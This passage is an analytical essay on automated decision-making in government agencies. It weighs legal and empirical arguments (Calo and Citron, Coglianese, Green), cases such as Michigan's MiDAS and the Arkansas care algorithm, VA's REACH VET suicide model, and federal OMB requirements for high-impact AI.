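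Calo and Citron acknowledge several limits. Cases that reach court are presumably among the worst, but they may also be the few that anyone has discovered. Because nobody sues over a system that works, lawsuits alone can't show which is true.

Most of the cases also come from the states, but the constitutional puzzle about delegation concerns Congress. Calo and Citron presume that state agencies have the same justification as federal ones. Their main federal example is the No-Fly List. In 2014 a federal court held that the government's procedures for challenging a listing violated due process and ordered it to create new ones.

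Citron and Calo also accept that officials could learn how their systems work and that designers could leave room for discretion, though "two decades of evidence" have left them sceptical. But De Liban's success in Arkansas suggests that the obstacle there was not technical. De Liban, a legal-aid lawyer, learned enough about the algorithm to show that it was wrong, and the department had far better access to it than he did.

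### What the cases prove about machine learning and the courts

MiDAS followed instructions that people had written. Fries had used statistical software to choose the Arkansas categories, but the algorithm itself was fixed code that a programmer could read. These failures therefore provide little direct evidence about the validated machine-learning systems that Coglianese defends. But if officials could not explain 17 pages of code, they will probably find it harder to explain software that learns its rules from data.

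The legal grounds for the rulings support Coglianese more than Citron and Calo. Judges applied familiar requirements of notice, a hearing, non-arbitrary decisions and public rulemaking, and needed no new doctrine for software. The federal orders in Arkansas and Idaho left the agencies free to automate if they explained and tested what they did. Citron deserves some credit, since De Liban told Calo and Citron that he had drawn on her 2008 article for his complaint.

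But this kind of correction is slow and expensive. The Arkansas plaintiffs' lawyers said it took hundreds of hours to expose a single error, and New York went on using the same algorithm. In *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence*, Haim (2024) argues that judges are badly placed to supervise such systems because they see cases sporadically and focus on individual mistakes, whereas an algorithm's faults are systemic. Haim puts more hope in agencies' internal rules and quality checks. But those depend on the officials whose competence Calo and Citron doubt, so the Arkansas department would have needed a court order or other outside pressure to adopt them.

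Agencies also make many mistakes when people make the decisions. In the year to September 2016, after MiDAS had stopped issuing fraud findings on its own, judges reversed or changed 41% of the Michigan agency's decisions that they reviewed. Steve Gray, who ran a legal project for unemployed workers and was one of MiDAS's leading critics, told Michigan Public (2015) that replacing human adjudicators could in itself be a good thing, because computers are more consistent and cheaper. His objection was that the agency had looked for fraud too broadly.

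### Does accuracy count as expertise?

Coglianese regards more accurate decisions as more expert ones. His example is the Department of Veterans Affairs, which adopted software to identify patients at risk of suicide because it did so better than experienced psychiatrists. He also thinks automation can help an agency follow its statute more closely. A national programme normally depends on thousands of officials, who may misunderstand or ignore their instructions, and software can prevent this "slippage and shirking".

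Arkansas officials made a version of that argument when they said that computers would not have favourites. But software that departs from the law does so in every case it applies to. The Arkansas algorithm disregarded severity across the whole programme, contrary to state regulations, whereas a lazy or biased nurse harms only the people on one caseload. Coglianese can fairly reply that he defends only responsible automation, which none of the four agencies practised, but the cases still give Calo and Citron reason to ask how many agencies will.

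Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, object to how the debate is framed. They distinguish the question of who is entitled to hold power from the questions of how that person should use it and for what ends. Being much better with money than a friend does not entitle you to run your friend's finances. Similarly, they argue, expertise and accuracy can improve decisions without giving anyone the right to make them. They name Calo and Citron among the scholars who confuse these questions.

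This objection seems right as philosophy, and it applies equally to Coglianese's case for accuracy. As an argument about American law, it is less damaging to Calo and Citron. They claim only that expertise is the usual reason for letting Congress delegate, not that experts may rule because they are experts. If that reason disappears, delegation needs another one, whatever philosophers mean by legitimacy.

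Stone and Mittelstadt also give critics of automation a different complaint, which is that automation often creates new power. They think power that is already legitimate does not need to be legitimised again, but when a vendor starts making choices that used to belong to officials, someone has to authorise the vendor's role. They are cautiously optimistic about doing this democratically. The state judge in the Arkansas case objected that the department never told the public it was replacing the nurses. On Stone and Mittelstadt's view, that may have been the worst thing about the system, and it would have been a defect even if the algorithm had been accurate.

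### Generative AI and federal rules

These lawsuits concerned decisions about individuals, but federal officials have since begun to use generative AI on the rules themselves. The Washington Post (2025), in *DOGE builds AI tool to cut 50 percent of federal regulations*, described a tool built by the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, to pick out rules for repeal. The housing department had used it to review 1,083 sections of its regulations in under two weeks. ProPublica (2026), in *Government by AI?*, reported that the Transportation Department planned to draft rules with Google's Gemini. Its general counsel told colleagues that they did not need perfect rules, only ones that were "good enough."

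Calo and Citron published their article before these tools existed, but it applies to them fairly well. An agency's expertise matters most when it makes rules, and the administration was cutting staff at the same time. An agency that loses the engineers and lawyers who know a subject, and then has a chatbot draft the rule, may have nobody left who can tell whether the draft is good. Coglianese came close to the same worry in 2026, when he refused to let an agency adopt an ozone limit on a chatbot's recommendation.

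A drafting tool leaves officials more chances to catch mistakes than MiDAS did. They can rewrite the text before it goes through the usual public comment and court review. If they do that competently, the software has saved them some drafting time and the legitimacy argument barely applies. It would apply fully if officials could not explain why a rule says what it does, as the Arkansas officials could not explain a disabled person's hours of care. The two news reports show agencies taking that risk, but they don't establish that a finished federal rule has failed in this way.

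## Comparisons of human and automated decisions, and the conditions each side sets

### Existing decisions as the baseline

In *A Framework for Governmental Use of Machine Learning*, a report for the Administrative Conference, Coglianese argues that when an agency considers automating a task, the alternative is an existing human process with its own faults, never "a Platonic ideal." Coglianese and Lai (2022) list many of these faults in *Assessing Automated Administration*. For example, officials look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and groups tend to exaggerate the biases their members share.

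Slow decisions are also a problem. According to The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms*, the Internal Revenue Service estimated in early 2022 that it still had as many as 35 million tax returns from 2021 to process. The agency planned to hire up to 10,000 people to process them.

Human failings show only that there is room for improvement. Coglianese and Lai cite two studies as evidence that software would do better in government. In the first, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) trained software on past bail cases from New York City and simulated what would have happened if it had chosen whom to release. They found that jailing could have fallen by up to 42% with no increase in crime, which in this study mainly meant missing a court date. The researchers had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, which they did by comparing strict judges with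 lenient ones.

The second study, by Hino, Benami and Brooks (2018), concerned inspections for water pollution. Sending inspectors to the facilities that software rated most likely to fail could have found up to seven times as many violators. That fell to about twice as many when the researchers gave every facility some chance of inspection and stayed within each state's budget.

Both results come from simulations, and both concern events that someone can check later, such as whether a defendant appears in court. No comparable event after a disability decision reveals whether the claimant met the legal definition. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, the legal scholars Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) write that algorithms generally outperform people at forecasting and at pursuing a specified goal, though many people still prefer a human to decide. In benefits work, the goal is often hard to specify.

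For disability claims, Coglianese relies more on evidence of inconsistency. In one Social Security office, some judges granted fewer than 10% of claims and others more than 90%. Federal law requires agencies to assign cases to these judges in rotation where practicable, so differences between their caseloads probably don't explain much of the gap.

If the strictest and most lenient judges did hear similar claims, at least one of them was often wrong. Suppose half of the claimants qualified. A judge who granted 10% of claims must have wrongly denied at least 40% of the claims she heard, and a judge who granted 90% must have wrongly approved at least 40%. If a different share qualified, the minimum error rate would be lower for one judge and higher for the other, but their average error rate would still be at least 40%.

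This is a serious criticism of those judges, but it doesn't show that a particular program would be more accurate. A program that denied everyone would be perfectly consistent. Software trained on the judges' past decisions might roughly reproduce their average, and nobody knows whether that average is right. The agency would need a better standard for accuracy, such as the panel of medical experts in Coglianese's sketch of an automated system.

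### Suicide prediction at the Department of Veterans Affairs

Researchers can check the record of Coglianese's other main example, the suicide prediction programme that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began in 2017, called REACH VET. Each month its original model ranked patients by suicide risk using 61 items from their health records, such as recent suicide attempts and emergency-room visits, according to Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025). It flagged the top 0.1%, and clinicians then reviewed their care and tried to contact them.

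Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET suicide prediction*, applied the original model to five months of records from 2018. In an average month, it flagged 6,276 of about 6.3 million patients. The flagged patients died by suicide at 19 times the rate of other patients, but they accounted for only 3.4 of the month's 179 suicides. The model therefore missed 98.1% of suicides, although its list was long enough to include all of them. When the researchers counted suicide attempts as well as deaths, it missed 85.5%.

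These figures don't show that psychiatrists would have done better, because the study did not compare them with the software. McCarthy, in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, reports that 72% of suicides occurred among patients whose answers to a questionnaire had not indicated suicidal thoughts. That is lower than 98.1%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because a questionnaire can flag far more than one patient in a thousand. The software may be most useful as an addition to other checks. GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022), a review by Congress's audit agency, found that the software identified veterans whom other screening programmes had missed.

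McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, compared flagged patients with those just below the cutoff, before and after the programme began. They linked the programme to fewer psychiatric admissions, more new safety plans and a 5% reduction in the probability of a documented suicide attempt, but found no effect on deaths within six months.

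In *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) followed a larger group for up to two years and again found no effect on suicide deaths. They estimated an 8% lower risk over two years, with an uncertainty range from 32% lower to 24% higher. They calculated that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over one year. The programme may therefore prevent some deaths, but nobody has shown that it does.

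Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who helped refine the model, told Government Executive that applying a different model to recently hospitalised veterans would, for the same money, identify three times as many of those who die by suicide. The Fuller Project, a news organisation, had also reported that the algorithm gave more weight to being a white man than to risk factors that mainly affect women. Only about 7% of the patients in the 2021 evaluation were women, so a model could perform poorly for them and still look accurate overall.

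Since June 2025, VA has used a new version of its model that now accounts for military sexual trauma and violence by a partner. It has 650 predictors and identifies cases better, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, but better identification does not necessarily reduce deaths.

REACH VET is also a weak guide to automating benefits, because an unnecessary phone call from a clinician to a wrongly flagged veteran does less harm than the loss of income when software wrongly denies a disability claim.

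### Random errors, repeated errors and human checks

Average accuracy doesn't show who is affected by the mistakes. Suppose an agency has two ways to decide 1,000 benefit claims, and each gets 100 wrong. In the first, officials make mistakes more or less at random. In the second, software wrongly denies the claims of all 100 people paid in cash and decides the rest correctly.

Both processes are 90% accurate. When officials decide, everyone has a 10% chance of a wrong decision, and a person who applies again will probably succeed. The software gets the decision wrong every time a person paid in cash applies, but makes no errors for anyone else. Coglianese and Lai argue in favour of automation that software is easier to repair, since one correction fixes all 100 cases, while retraining many officials is harder. But someone first has to notice the pattern, and an agency that handles appeals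 one at a time may not. A validation test that reports only average accuracy wouldn't reveal it either, so the agency should also report errors separately for different kinds of claimant.

Solove and Matsumi (2024), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the comparison itself. They call the case for replacing fallible people with machines the "Awful Human Argument" and consider it far too optimistic for decisions about human beings. They argue that machines rely on what can be counted, which can change what is being decided, so a machine's decision is not simply a human's decision without the bias. For example, a disability examiner can consider a claimant's own account of her pain, but software that uses only test results and diagnostic codes may be answering a narrower question.

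This matters little for adding up income and a great deal for deciding asylum claims. Coglianese makes a similar distinction. He suggests that an agency might find enough X-rays to train software to assess miners' claims for black lung benefits, but that asylum seekers' fears of persecution may arise from circumstances too varied to supply comparable data. His concern is practical and more data could resolve it, but Solove and Matsumi's objection would remain.

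Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies that rely on human oversight and concluded that people generally can't do the job these policies give them. This casts doubt on the obvious compromise of letting software recommend and a person decide. He argues that oversight policies can make matters worse by giving a faulty system legitimacy and letting agencies and vendors avoid blame. Michigan's investigators upheld many of the software's false fraud findings, which is consistent with Green's account.

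Green would instead require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed human checks work, and get public approval before using it. His criticism applies most strongly to an official who approves one recommendation after another. A decision-maker in a contested hearing has more to consider, because the claimant can present new evidence and argue that the software is wrong.

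### What each side would require

None of the authors would let an agency automate merely because software is available. Coglianese and Lai set four preconditions:

- the agency has the money, staff and computing resources to build, test and oversee the system;
- it can state the goal precisely enough for mathematics;
- it has plenty of relevant data on repeated decisions;
- those data match the people the system will judge, and the agency can update them as circumstances change.

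The second condition is hard to meet because an agency can state a goal precisely and still choose the wrong one. Software would optimize for whichever goal it was given. Coglianese gives the example of child-resistant packaging for medicines. Regulators first set standards for how well a package kept children out. Many adults then couldn't open the packages easily and left them open, so the regulators had to redefine the goal.

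If a task meets the preconditions, Coglianese and Lai want officials to ask whether automation would improve on current practice for the agency, the people directly affected, and society. The system need not be better in every way. They would accept a few more mistakes in sorting letters in exchange for a large saving, but not in spotting dangers on an oil rig. Coglianese also finds the *Mathews* test too narrow for this choice because it would usually come down to which process is more accurate. He suggests rating the human and automated processes on a longer list of criteria, without converting every criterion into dollars. The agency would then check the software on cases that people also decide.

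Citron's 2008 proposals start with the individual claimant. She would require an audit trail that records the facts and rules behind each automated decision, so that the agency can write a notice the claimant can answer. Hearing officers would receive training on automation bias and would have to explain in detail why they relied on a computer's result. Agencies would test their software before launch and whenever policy changed, and open the code to outside scrutiny. She would bar agencies from automating decisions that depend on discretionary standards instead of fixed rules.

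An audit trail works well for a rule-based system, which can record each rule it applies. It helps less with machine learning, where a complete record of the calculations may still not explain the result. Validation doesn't explain the result either, so an agency could validate its system, keep an audit trail, and still be unable to give a claimant an adequate reason.

Calo and Citron set a broader rule in 2021, that a tool must strengthen an agency's expertise and responsiveness. Their two examples of suitable tools are software that flags police officers who may be heading for misconduct, so that supervisors can step in early, and computer models that let officials explore a policy's effects before choosing it.

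The first closely resembles REACH VET, which also uses a prediction to direct human attention. The second resembles Coglianese and Lehr's simulation of a workplace-safety rule, except that they would let the software select the rule. The two sides could therefore approve many of the same tools and still disagree about software that makes the final decision.

Calo and Citron's rule is harder to test than Coglianese and Lai's, because any agency can claim that a new tool adds to its expertise. One practical test would be to plant errors in a sample of results and see whether the staff can find and explain them, which the Arkansas officials probably could not have done.

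### Federal requirements for high-impact AI

Federal agencies now have to meet some of these conditions. In memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025, OMB set minimum practices for high-impact AI. The uses it presumes to be high-impact include granting or ending important benefits, detecting benefit fraud and imposing penalties. An agency that doesn't follow the practices for a high-impact system must stop using it.

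| Condition | Who proposes it | OMB's minimum practices |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with the existing process | Coglianese and Lai | Yes, in a written impact assessment |
| Testing | Coglianese and Lai; Citron | Yes, before launch and during use |
| Audit trail for each decision | Citron | No; only traceability in monitoring, where possible |
| Notice explaining the decision | Citron | No |
| Safeguards at hearings | Citron | Human review and appeal "when appropriate" |
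| No automation of discretionary standards | Citron | No |
| Tool must strengthen the agency's expertise | Calo and Citron | No, but operators must have training |

OMB's approach is closest to Coglianese and Lai's, though it doesn't require an agency to show that the new system is better than the old one. The agency must describe the expected benefits "as compared to existing agency processes", and an employee who did not help develop the system must review the assessment. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum told agencies to notify people whom AI had adversely affected, but the Trump administration's version dropped this requirement. The omission matters less where due process or a benefits statute already requires notice.

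Much else in the memoranda stayed the same after the change of president. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces both versions to a decade of work by civil society, industry and academics, which led to the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

The most important gap is that OMB's definition of AI excludes systems whose behaviour depends only on rules that people wrote. The minimum practices would therefore not apply to a federal copy of Colorado's benefits system, or to a federal copy of Michigan's fraud software if it ran only on its logic trees. The memorandum also doesn't bind states. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk or unacceptably impede critical operations, and small, short pilots are exempt.

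Agencies had until April 3, 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* found mixed compliance. The Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required information for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others out of deployment. The State Department listed no appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact uses. The Energy Department reclassified two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant as not high-impact, which exempted them. Five departments, including Justice, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, had posted no update.

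Reclassification may be reasonable for an office assistant, but it is more troubling for software that helps judge people. OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it serves as a principal basis for screening job applicants. In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI supporting the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). The two positions are formally compatible, because AI can support a decision without being a principal basis for it. But if Green is right about how people use recommendations, a score that officially only supports a decision may in practice determine it.

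New record-keeping advice also falls short of requiring the audit trails Citron proposes. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* says that using an AI platform does not by itself create a federal record. Whether a prompt, output or audit trail counts depends on circumstances such as whether the agency relied on it to make a decision. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports that the Archives sees no "one size fits all" approach.

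Output that an agency used to deny a claim would probably qualify as a record. But agencies may destroy some "intermediary" records once they have created the next record. Unless another law requires the agency to keep these records, a claimant could find that it properly archived the denial letter but destroyed the material behind it.
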